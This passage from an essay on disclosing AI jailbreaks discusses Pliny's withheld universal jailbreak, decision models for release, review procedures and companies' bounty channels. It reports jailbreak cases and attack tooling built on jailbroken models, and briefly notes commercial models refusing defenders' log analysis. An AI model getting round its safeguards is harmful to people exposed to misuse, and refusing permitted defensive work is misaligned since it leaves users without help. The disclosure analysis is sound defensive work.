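The two fears also affect whether a researcher tells the developer. Someone who fears misuse has every reason to report a flaw quickly, because a fix removes the danger, but someone who fears a ban may hesitate to report it even privately. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks, so a private report to the company could reach the officials Pliny was worried about. The promise is sensible, since officials should hear about serious flaws. But if they respond by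 withdrawing products over minor findings, some researchers will stop reporting, and the flaws will stay open for whoever finds them next.

The serious objection to withholding for this reason is that, if Pliny's jailbreak gave people substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons, the government might have been right to restrict the model, and he would have been denying it the information it needed to decide. He had no special standing to make that choice for everyone else. His best defence is the Fable 5 order, which cut off a product used, by Anthropic's count, by hundreds of millions of people because of a finding that weaker models could reproduce. Distrusting officials who did that is reasonable, but it would have been better to have the jailbreak tested properly, so that they could base their decision on more reliable information than a rumour.

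The announcement also worked against Pliny's aim of protecting the models. If officials ban models because they hear about jailbreaks, announcing a universal one is risky even without the prompt. Pliny may have thought that officials react more to vivid examples than to bare claims, or he may have wanted people to know what he had found. He could also have been trying to reach experts he didn't know, as Leahy did when he announced his plans for GPT-2.

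### Would publication have added danger?

Pliny's doubt was plausible for skilled attackers, who already had other ways to get past models' safeguards. 0DIN reports that it had found 11 attacks from its catalogue that worked on Fable 5 when the suspension interrupted its tests. The British testers needed only hours to get past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. Three days before Pliny's announcement, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models.

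The same evidence is less comforting about unskilled users, who might paste a free prompt but not pay a criminal for a tool. 0DIN's figures also show that old jailbreaks wear out. Its catalogue contained 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 that worked on Opus 4.8, compared with the 11 for Fable 5. The fewer known attacks still work on a model, the more a new one is worth. (0DIN earns its living from jailbreaks, and it may count successes more generously than Anthropic does. Anthropic maintained at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.)

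Pliny's argument that attackers can switch models has a similar weakness. It holds when a less protected model can do the same job, as with the flaws in Amazon's report, but not when the best-protected model is much more capable than the alternatives, because an attacker who switches then gets worse help. Whether Pliny's jailbreak would have added danger therefore depends on which models it worked on and what they could do once jailbroken. The public had no way to tell whether he was right.

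### The case for publishing at once

Before July 2026, Pliny would usually have answered such doubts by publishing and letting people see for themselves. One argument for publishing is that companies fix what embarrasses them. By his account, Anthropic had trained its models heavily against one of his published prompts before the 2025 challenge, but an adapted version still got him about halfway through. Publication had therefore led the company to address that prompt without fixing the underlying weakness.

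Amazon's finding got a quicker and more thorough response. Within about two and a half weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocked the technique more than 99% of the time. The pressure came from a government order, which an independent researcher cannot arrange and should not want to. The new classifier also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Immediate publication encourages this kind of hasty fix and gives attackers the prompt while the company is still working on it.

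Publication also spreads knowledge. John V said that security start-ups collect material from Pliny's Discord community to build protective products. Students learn there too, and many have no other way into the field. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models, the leading commercial models refused to help because the logs contained attack code, so its staff had to use an open-weight model. That supports Pliny's complaint that guardrails can hinder defenders more than attackers.

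However, criminals can read a public collection as easily as a start-up can. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in attacks. Defenders would lose little if developers saw a dangerous prompt a few weeks before everyone else, and Pliny had already accepted delayed release in principle when he said data could come out later.

Distrust of developers is probably Pliny's best argument. The company that receives a report also judges it, and he had already lost two such disputes with Anthropic. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported another researcher's claim that a jailbreak still worked and that the company wasn't answering his emails. He said he had described the jailbreak in July with collaborators from the software security institute that runs CERT/CC. If he is right, the flaw was still unfixed about five months later.

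A researcher who distrusts a company can still warn it first. The AI evaluation group Transluce treats universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and tells developers about them in advance when that is likely to reduce harm. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* also preserves the group's freedom to publish, partly to keep developers accountable. This is better than either instant publication or indefinite silence, because the company gets time to work on a fix but cannot block publication. Pliny could have followed this policy and still kept the prompt private, as Barton-Cooper did.

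### What an unverified claim is worth

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of what had come of Pliny's announcement. Nobody seems to have said which experts contacted him or whether he showed them the technique. No developer is known to have confirmed it, and he doesn't appear to have published it. He could have shared it privately, and a developer could have confirmed it privately. A company that had fixed the flaw or a government agency that had been briefed on it would have little reason to say so.

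His claim is believable because he has published many working jailbreaks, and the UK institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that universal ones existed that summer. But Anthropic had disputed his most recent big claim six weeks earlier, and this time he gave the public even less to examine. The public can't test a secret jailbreak, so a well-known hacker risks almost nothing by announcing one and may get credit for both skill and responsibility. Beren Millidge noticed the same temptation among people with secret ideas for improving AI.

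The word "universal" adds to the uncertainty because Pliny and Anthropic define it differently. Pliny uses it for a prompt template or a series of prompts that consistently gets around a model's guardrails. Anthropic uses it for a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The podcast's hosts recalled that in the 2025 challenge Anthropic wanted one jailbreak to pass all eight stages. Pliny questioned what "one jailbreak" means when the inputs change and the attack takes several messages. A method that needs expert adjustment for each request might meet his definition but not a stricter one, and it would be much less useful to a beginner.

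He could have made the claim easier to check without revealing the prompt. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the text, a short code calculated from it, would have let him prove later that he had that exact text in July, though not that it worked. To show that it worked, he could have let a university group choose requests that the model refuses but that would be harmless if answered, then run his prompt on them under supervision and publish the score. Supervision matters because Anthropic complained in June that some of his answers had come from a different model.

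If Pliny tested the jailbreak on Fable 5, Anthropic may also have had a copy, even though he withheld it from the public. The company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks. Someone there would still have to find the prompt among an enormous number of ordinary conversations.

Without any such check, a developer still has reason to email Pliny about the claim, since asking takes little effort and the flaw could be serious. Officials should not treat the claim as evidence for a ban, and other researchers can't treat it as evidence that withholding works. It would have been more useful if Pliny had explained what "for now" meant. Because he was worried about bans, he could have promised to review the decision once the government published clear rules on when it would withdraw a model.

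## How a lone researcher can decide, and whom to ask

Pliny announced his jailbreak before inviting experts to contact him, and Connor Leahy announced his copy of GPT-2 before asking for objections. A researcher who wants advice before going public has to ask for it without giving away the finding. They also have to decide how much to trust their own judgement, which is less reliable than it feels when others may be facing the same choice.

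### Why well-meaning people release too much

In 1859 Thomas Austin had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but one person was enough. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. Everyone in a group may judge an action honestly, but the person who judges it most favourably is the one who acts. The larger the group, the more that person is likely to have overestimated the action's value.

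In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, and the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose five careful, well-meaning people independently find the same jailbreak. Publishing it would do more harm than good, but each has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring publication. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is 41%. With ten people, it rises to 65%.

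If everyone kept to the result of a majority vote, the group would go wrong only about 0.9% of the time, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong at once. But this assumes that people make their mistakes independently. If there is a 5% chance that all five are wrong together, perhaps because they have read the same faulty test result, and each person's overall chance of error stays at 10%, the vote goes wrong about 5.1% of the time, six times as often. (Without a vote, the chance that somebody publishes falls to about 28%, because shared mistakes leave fewer chances for one person to be wrong alone.) Five friends from the same online forum are therefore less useful as reviewers than five people whose mistakes are independent.

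A lone researcher usually can't hold such a vote, because they don't know who else has the finding and can't ask without revealing it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest two remedies that need no communication. One is to set a higher bar for publishing by estimating its value on the assumption that everyone else with the finding has decided against it. In their example, the estimated benefit has to exceed about half the size of a typical estimation error if two people could act, and the full size if four could.

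People are poor at this kind of correction. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) discusses an experiment by Holt and Sherman in which a buyer bids for a company whose value only the seller knows. The seller accepts any bid that at least matches the value, so an accepted bid is a sign that the company may be worth less than the buyer hoped. In one version, the best bid was 3.00, a buyer who missed this point would bid 3.56, and real buyers bid even more. In another, the best bid was 1.00, a buyer who made the same mistake would bid 0.81, and real buyers bid even less. Bidding for an imaginary company is very different from deciding whether to publish a jailbreak, but the results are a reason to be wary of relying on instinct to allow for what other people know.

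The other, easier remedy is an imagined vote. The researcher publishes only if they believe most of the people able to publish would be in favour. They can still think the others are wrong, but they don't act on it. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". The other groups known to have copied GPT-2 were all keeping their copies private, so an imagined vote would probably have gone against Gokaslan and Cohen. It would not have been conclusive, since some of those groups may have had commercial reasons.

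Bostrom and colleagues raise Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an objection to their own advice. The papers revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most people with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the unilateral acts that turned out well and forget the rest. They also suggest that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg. The second reply is more useful for AI researchers. Some people never learn to build a dangerous tool because they think it is a bad idea, so a vote among those who can build it leans towards release. If a finding mainly embarrasses a company, the company's staff are the wrong people to vote on releasing it.

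### When the curse runs the other way

The same arithmetic produces too much secrecy when any one person can block publication, as under Conjecture's rules. If each of a project's five members has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless paper, at least one of them will block it 41% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

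A researcher can tell whether the unilateralist's curse favors release or withholding by counting the people who could release the finding and the people who could block it. Many jailbreakers could assemble a jailbreak from public parts, so its finder has reason to be more cautious than their own estimate suggests. If a paper has six authors and each can veto publication, each has reason to be more willing to publish. Someone who really is the only person with a finding faces neither bias, though they could still be wrong about whether to release it.

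That risk includes being wrong about the danger. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes researchers who reported in 2013 that they had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they published without the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. Withholding the sequence also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, their results contradicted the claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. The secrecy had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than the researchers thought.

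Bostrom wrote in 2011 that in many cases "the best response is no response". He thought that people may do too little to gather and spread information, even after allowing for the hazards.

### What a delay buys

Suppose other people rediscover a finding at a constant rate λ. The chance that nobody else has found it after time t is then e^(−λt). If the researcher withholds it for a period T, the expected time during which nobody else knows it is the integral of this chance from 0 to T, which is (1 − e^(−λT))/λ.

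The table is an illustration, with invented rates. It shows the expected months of exclusive knowledge.

| Average time until rediscovery | Withhold for 3 months | Withhold for 12 months | Withhold indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 24 months | 2.8 | 9.4 | 24 |

If rediscovery takes six months on average, withholding a finding for three months delays its spread by about 2.4 months on average, and somebody else has a 39% chance of finding it within that time. Withholding it for a year gives only a little more than twice that delay. If rediscovery takes a month on average, a long silence is almost pointless.

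Researchers don't know which row of the table applies to them, so a long delay is worth less than a single estimate suggests. Someone who thinks one month and 24 months equally likely should average the two results. For a year's silence, this gives 5.2 months of exclusive knowledge. Putting the average time of 12.5 months into the formula would give 7.7, which is too optimistic. The rate also probably rises as AI systems take on more research, rather than staying constant as assumed, so the later months of a long silence are worth less than the table implies.

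As with any delay, these months help most if somebody uses them to fix the flaw or prepare for it.

Shevlane and Dafoe object to part of this reasoning in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They agree that it matters whether attackers would discover a finding on their own. But they think researchers should ignore the chance that another researcher will soon publish it, and should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group justifies its own release by pointing to the others, they will all release without feeling responsible.

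This argument is persuasive when the other researchers are also holding back, as the groups with copies of GPT-2 were, but less so when the likely publisher rejects restraint on principle, as Pliny usually does. A researcher who acted as if Pliny would hold back would overestimate how much time developers had. The sensible compromise is to use the estimate of rediscovery to decide how quickly to warn people and when to review the decision, but not as an excuse to publish first.

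### Who gains from each part of a release

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whom publication would help. Asking only whether a finding is dangerous seldom helps a researcher decide, because most findings are a little dangerous to somebody. Publication most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply the finding but couldn't have discovered it. Expert attackers could discover it alone, and incompetent ones couldn't use it.

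Each part of a project helps different people. A scientific insight helps people who are nearly expert enough to have had it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, because an expert could rewrite it from the paper. A trained model is most useful to people who can't afford to train one. The researcher can judge the paper, the code and the model separately, and may decide to publish only the paper.

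The researcher should then ask the same questions about defenders. Defenders may already know about the problem, in which case the warning adds little, or they may have no way to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a software company can often write a fix in weeks and send it to every user over the internet, but that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which are much harder to change. People recognise a colleague by voice, for example, and no software update can change that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

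They were writing in 2020, before jailbreaks became a common problem. A jailbreak of a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers is more like a software flaw than a cloned voice, because one company can fix it for everybody. Maple and colleagues allow for this by asking whether anyone can patch the weakness. They also ask how severe it is, whether it carries over to other systems and whether attackers can use it at scale. They distinguish information that documents a weakness from information that materially reduces the effort, skill or money needed to exploit it. That distinction is probably the most useful test for someone editing a draft, because it can be applied to one paragraph at a time.

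Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle. The more pieces an attacker still lacks, the less dangerous it is to publish any one of them, and the piece that is hardest to find is the most dangerous. That piece could be a broadly useful technique or practical know-how mentioned in passing rather than the main result. They also advise considering who the likely abusers are. A few highly skilled abusers probably know an easily discovered fact already, so sharing it widely does little harm. But publicising even an easy discovery can be risky if the likely abusers are numerous and unskilled, as with Icaro Lab's poems.

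Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, since underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it. But their botulinum example shows that caution can prolong the uncertainty. They partly resolve this by placing a high value on information that clarifies the size of a hazard, so a researcher who is unsure should try to find out more before deciding to keep the finding secret.

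A researcher should keep the investigation small. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find flaws in software that screens DNA orders to take as few steps as possible towards an actual biological hazard, because a practical demonstration can itself spread dangerous knowledge. Barton-Cooper's test of his own tool carried a similar risk.

### What one person can do with a checklist

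The checklists for these decisions are mostly written for researchers who belong to an organisation. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and other groups with an interest in AI, comes closest to advising individuals in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It suggests that they ask colleagues what their work could lead to, get to know people in other disciplines, hold a seminar on possible consequences and report how much computing power they used. It also recommends concentrating on what the new work adds, because otherwise every paper on face recognition could repeat the same general warning about surveillance.

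Some of this would backfire with a seriously dangerous finding. A researcher who presented it at a seminar would reveal it to everyone in the room, and an attacker could learn from the computing figure how much computing power a copy would need. Partnership on AI acknowledges that a published list of possible misuses could serve as a "roadmap" for abusers, and suggests redacting parts of it.

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more precise procedure, written for the research organisation RAND. Before the work is approved, the project's leader fills in a short form, which usually takes under 30 minutes. A second form takes about an hour and is due within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint. The team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse on five-point scales,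 then combines the scores on a grid to find the project's level of risk. At the end, the team fills in both forms again in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

A lone researcher could easily copy the timing of the checks in RAND's scheme, and with the final check, Rich Barton-Cooper might have noticed his tool's jailbreak without relying on luck. The scores are less trustworthy, because someone who gives their own project a two for likelihood may mean only that they don't expect trouble. That is why RAND's scheme has managers and an independent body look at the answers.

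Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is more concerned with who decides. His procedure requires a committee of at least three: the project's leader, a safety reviewer unconnected with the study and an outside expert in the subject. To restrict anything, they must sign a document that covers five points:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how bad it would be
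- whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would reduce it
- how much to release, from everything down to a delayed publication
- a date or event that will lead them to reconsider

If any point is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. This rule is unusual, and it is valuable because it makes the person who wants secrecy justify it. Navaie also proposes a public log of every restriction, with the names of those who signed, and would let outsiders appeal to a new committee with at least half its members uninvolved in the original decision.

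The table shows how much of this advice one person could follow.

| Step | Recommended by | Practical for one person? |
|---|---|---|
| Write down possible misuse before starting | Lewis and colleagues; Atanda and colleagues | Yes, in about half an hour |
| Judge the paper, code and model separately | *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* | Yes |
| Repeat the assessment at the end | Atanda and colleagues | Yes |
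| Hold a seminar on consequences | Partnership on AI | Only for mild hazards |
| Sign a five-point record with two outsiders | Navaie | Yes, if two suitable people agree |
| Offer an appeal to a new committee | Navaie | Rarely |
| Consult a standing advisory board | Partnership on AI | No, unless someone sets one up |

Finding the two outsiders is the hardest practical step. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute recommended a network of peers after public consultations in 2020, and Partnership on AI proposed a database of experts willing to assess consequences. Either would help a researcher with no contacts more than another checklist would.

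### Choosing reviewers and telling them very little

Two outside reviewers are probably enough for most findings. With the researcher's own vote, that makes three. If each voter has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Adding two more reviewers would reduce this to 0.9%, but it would also increase the risk of a leak, a difficulty Conjecture summarized as "trust does not scale." If each outsider has a 2% chance of leaking the finding, going from two to four raises the chance of a leak from 4% to 8%. These percentages are invented, and a leak to one friend is less serious than publication, but the extra reviewers would have to be very discreet to be worth having.

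The reviewers should differ from the researcher and from each other. One should know the technology well enough to notice a faulty test, and the other should know the people who might get hurt. Bostrom argues that scholars tend to think their own field deserves support, so less biased outsiders should take part. A friend who helped build the tool is a poor choice, as is a rival who wants to publish first. An employee of the affected company may be the best person to judge a fix, but has an interest in keeping the flaw quiet.

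The first message to a potential reviewer should contain no details. In it, the researcher can mention having a finding that might be harmful and ask whether the reviewer would discuss it in confidence. A suitable promise is to follow the rule proposed in *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, which is not to pass on information that the person sharing it considers dangerous. Reviewers can agree to this without fear of losing control of their own research, because they remain free to talk about anything they already knew or later discover themselves.

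If the reviewer agrees, the researcher can describe what the finding makes possible, how often it works, who could use it and what stops them now. This is usually enough to judge the harm. The technical reviewer may be the only one who needs to see the method, preferably on the researcher's own screen so that no copy leaves the room. The researcher should also present any evidence that the finding is not dangerous, since a reviewer who hears only an alarming summary will probably favour secrecy.

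Both reviewers should write down their votes and reasons before they hear anyone else's. Otherwise the second may simply follow the first, and the votes won't be independent. A majority should decide, but since a pause can be reversed and publication can't, the group could wait 30 days and consult one more person if anyone objects to release. Members should not each have a permanent veto. If each of the three voters had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, vetoes would suppress 27% of the findings that ought to be published.

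Before the vote, everyone else who has a copy must agree to accept the result, because a vote that one holder is free to ignore doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who won't promise to abide by a vote might reasonably lose their say in it.

One of the reviewers should keep the record, because the researcher has the strongest motive to remember the reasons selectively. It should cover Navaie's five points, which fit on a page, along with the votes, any dissent and a date for review. His public log is harder to recommend to someone working alone, because readers can infer from even a vague entry under a known jailbreaker's name that there is something to look for. The group could instead keep the record private until the finding comes out, then publish it.

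### Whether review improves decisions

Nobody seems to have compared release decisions that went through peer review with decisions that didn't. The nearest evidence is *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a survey of 54 papers about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In 31 of the papers, the authors recognised that the work could help attackers as well as defenders. Seven of those 31 papers involved specific countermeasures, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving defenders advice tailored to language models, compared with one of the other 23. Authors who recognise a danger therefore seem more likely to act on it, but most still take no specific countermeasures.

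The 31 papers that discussed dual use were also more likely to share the risky material. Nineteen of them released their source code or prompts, compared with eight of the other 23. Perhaps people who share their code feel more need to explain themselves. Or writing about misuse may make authors feel that they have dealt with it, which Partnership on AI had warned of as "a false sense of security". A survey can't separate these explanations. But withholding code is a poor sign of caution, since 15 of the 27 papers that withheld theirs never recognised dual use.

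Formal review has an uneven history in biology. Partnership on AI describes how the US government's biosecurity advisory board recommended redacting parts of some research, then reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the scientists would have followed the original advice. Atanda and colleagues report that slow and opaque procedures have kept most biosecurity research out of such reviews. In the botulinum case, a journal approved a restriction that probably did more harm than good.

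The newer procedures have had only preliminary tests. RAND's team tried its questions in a tabletop exercise and on some of its own projects. Navaie reports good agreement among scorers who applied his broader set of research standards to eight papers, but the scoring didn't test the committee that decides on hazards, and the scorers could agree and still be wrong. He plans further validation.

The main reasons to ask two people are therefore the arithmetic and the little time it takes. Reviewers are more likely to catch a plain mistake, such as the faulty tests that misled Leahy about his model, than to settle a close question about future harm. Avoiding a plain mistake that nobody can undo is still worth a few hours of their time.

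### An invented finding, from discovery to decision

Marta, a schoolteacher, has spent three years recording birds and noting exactly where each one sang. She trains a model on her recordings and finds that it can use the birdsong in the background of an outdoor video to estimate where someone filmed it. Ecologists could use the model to sort old recordings, but a violent man could also use it to find a former partner who posts videos from her new garden.

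Marta tests the model on her own videos and on some from colleagues who have agreed to help, but not on strangers'. It places 61 out of 100 to within a kilometre. She then notices that many of these videos come from gardens that also appear in the training data. On videos from new places it manages only 34, which is still enough to expose somebody who posts every week.

Marta spends half an hour writing down who might misuse her work. A good naturalist could already do the same job by ear in a few days. Few stalkers have that skill, but many could use a free app. A paper on the method would help a competent programmer, who would still need a large collection of recordings with exact locations. Marta had planned to put her recordings online because they seemed like the harmless part of the project, but she now realises that they are the hardest part to replace.

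She guesses that somebody with a similar collection will take, on average, either six months or two years to have the same idea. Six months of silence would then give video sites an average of 3.8 or 5.3 months, or about four and a half if both guesses are equally likely. They could use that time to make it easy for people to remove the sound from all their old videos at once.

She asks Dele, who advises stalking victims at a charity, and Ruth, an acoustics engineer she has met twice, to review the work. She passes over her best friend from the birdwatching club, who loves the project. Her first message says only that she has a tool that might reveal private information from ordinary videos. After both promise confidentiality, she explains by phone what the tool does and how often it works. Ruth visits to check the test and finds nothing else wrong with it. Neither reviewer takes away a copy.

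They consider publishing everything, publishing a warning without the model or recordings, and saying nothing. Marta and Ruth vote for the warning. Dele votes for silence, because the news would give abusers an idea that hardly any of them have had. The warning wins two to one, but under the rule they agreed at the start, Dele's objection means a 30-day wait and another opinion. They consult a second victims' adviser, who thinks a warning would help as long as people can act on it the same day. She would not publish it until the sites have had a chance to add the button for removing sound. Dele still prefers silence but accepts the result.

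Marta writes to the two largest video sites to say that she will publish in 90 days. Her article will give the overall score and explain how to remove sound from a video, but it won't list the regions where the model works best. She keeps the model and the recordings, and offers to run ecologists' clips through the model herself. Ruth files a page with the reasons, the votes and Dele's dissent. All three agree to meet on a set date in September to decide whether to keep withholding the model, or sooner if anyone else publishes one like it.

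## Where an independent researcher can report a finding

Marta could use two video sites to warn the people at risk. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' chatbots must find out which companies accept such reports, what they want in return, and whether any of them would warn the others.

In their *FLARE-AI* paper, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws, from developers' reward schemes to public databases of incidents. Three let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. The reporting forms range from seven to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to had not known that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

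### Bounties that require silence

Companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks.

OpenAI has a private programme for reporting biology jailbreaks. In July 2026 it made the programme permanent, replacing a temporary contest, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers apply with their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. The earlier contest offered the full prize to the first person to get answers to five biology questions with a single prompt, without triggering moderation (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). That contest's NDA covered "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

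OpenAI also opened a public safety bounty in March 2026, but it excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The program accepts reports of text that hijacks a user's AI agent if the attack works at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post, argues that this threshold is far too high. The objection is sound, because an attacker who can reach thousands of users doesn't need to succeed with half of them. OpenAI's largest rewards are in its general bug bounty, which pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

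Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks since its early invitation-only programs. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited researchers to attack classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released. The company's bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons now works much like OpenAI's. Researchers must be accepted and sign an NDA, and they may not discuss even a fixed jailbreak without Anthropic's "express consent".

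An NDA can stop a researcher from publishing a dangerous prompt before the company has fixed the weakness, but that doesn't justify silence after the fix. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs for full prompts and harmful answers. They would let researchers tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period.

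When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to publish the details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, with some allowance for when a patch comes out. It gives researchers who join its weapons bounty no date for making their findings public.

Anyone who finds a jailbreak that works on several developers' models should therefore write to the other developers before signing an NDA with one of them, because it may be unclear afterwards whether the NDA allows this.

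### Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic's terms for cyberattack jailbreaks are much looser. After the government lifted its suspension of Fable 5, the company opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak there without an NDA, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

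Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the suspension pressured the company into opening this channel, which is plausible. Anthropic could argue that weapons information stays dangerous after a developer fixes the jailbreak that produced it, but this is a reason to redact the model's answers, not to forbid all discussion of the jailbreak.

Anthropic also published a draft scale for grading these reports, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Graders score four things:

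- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

They add the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, they stop at level 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but it would be level 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

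The scale could make an overreaction less likely. The finding behind the Fable 5 suspension would presumably have scored at or near zero, since Anthropic said weaker models could reproduce it. But Anthropic drew up the scale after that dispute and grades reports about its own product, so an outside grader would make the scores more credible.

Keeping a finding secret can also lower its score. A technique scores zero for ease of discovery if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. That makes sense as a measure of urgency, but if companies ever based rewards on the scale, researchers who kept their findings secret could earn less than those who leaked them.

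### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude

Google announced a reward programme for AI flaws with payments of up to $20,000, but SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through its products instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but Google sent no acknowledgement. They could also report illegal content through a form, but Google did not promise to act on reports. Neither option let them explain the jailbreak that had produced the answer.

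In July 2025, Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the bounty still excluded jailbreaks a year later.

SpaceXAI also excludes them from its bounty, but when the company was called xAI, its public security contact file listed an email address for them. Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from that address.

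Anthropic also asks researchers to email it jailbreaks that fall outside its public security bounty. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher without a place in a bounty has nowhere to take a weapons jailbreak. It is unclear whether Anthropic's promises about ordinary security flaws, which include acknowledging a report within three business days, also apply to these jailbreak reports.

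### Brokers and public bodies

Mozilla set up 0DIN, which takes reports about any company's models and pays for some of the reports. Longpre and colleagues found that 0DIN coordinates with other organisations and allows public disclosure, but not anonymity. SecurityWeek wrote about ChatGPT-4o jailbreaks from 0DIN's programme and printed one of the prompts in full. It could no longer reproduce the jailbreaks, which suggests that OpenAI had fixed them.

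Paying researchers for jailbreaks may keep some away from criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel might sell on the black market. But a broker makes money from the jailbreaks it collects, so before selling one, a researcher should ask who will see it and when.

CERT/CC has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988 and also accepts reports of AI flaws. It passes a report to the affected companies, helps arrange an embargo, and usually publishes a notice at the end. The reporter can remain anonymous.

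Governments also have AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test models with developers' cooperation. Neither seems to have a public form for reporting jailbreaks, but a researcher can write to them. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has a form for reporting security incidents involving any system. The form has at least 18 required fields.

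| Channel | Who may submit a jailbreak | What the researcher may publish | Who tells other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Nothing that the NDA covers | Unclear whether the researcher may |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Nothing without Anthropic's consent | Unclear whether the researcher may |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | The finding, once Anthropic agrees the timing | The researcher |
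| Google's feedback buttons | Any user | No agreed terms | The researcher |
| SpaceXAI's email address | Anyone | No agreed terms | The researcher |
| 0DIN | Anyone willing to be identified | The finding, under 0DIN's terms | 0DIN, in some cases |
| CERT/CC | Anyone | The finding, after the embargo | CERT/CC |

### David Kuszmar's search for a recipient

David Kuszmar, an independent researcher, found a jailbreak for ChatGPT in November 2024 and named it Time Bandit. EM360Tech, a technology site, reports that he tried to contact OpenAI and government officials but got no adequate response. He told the news site BleepingComputer that for weeks "it felt like I was physically being crushed to death."

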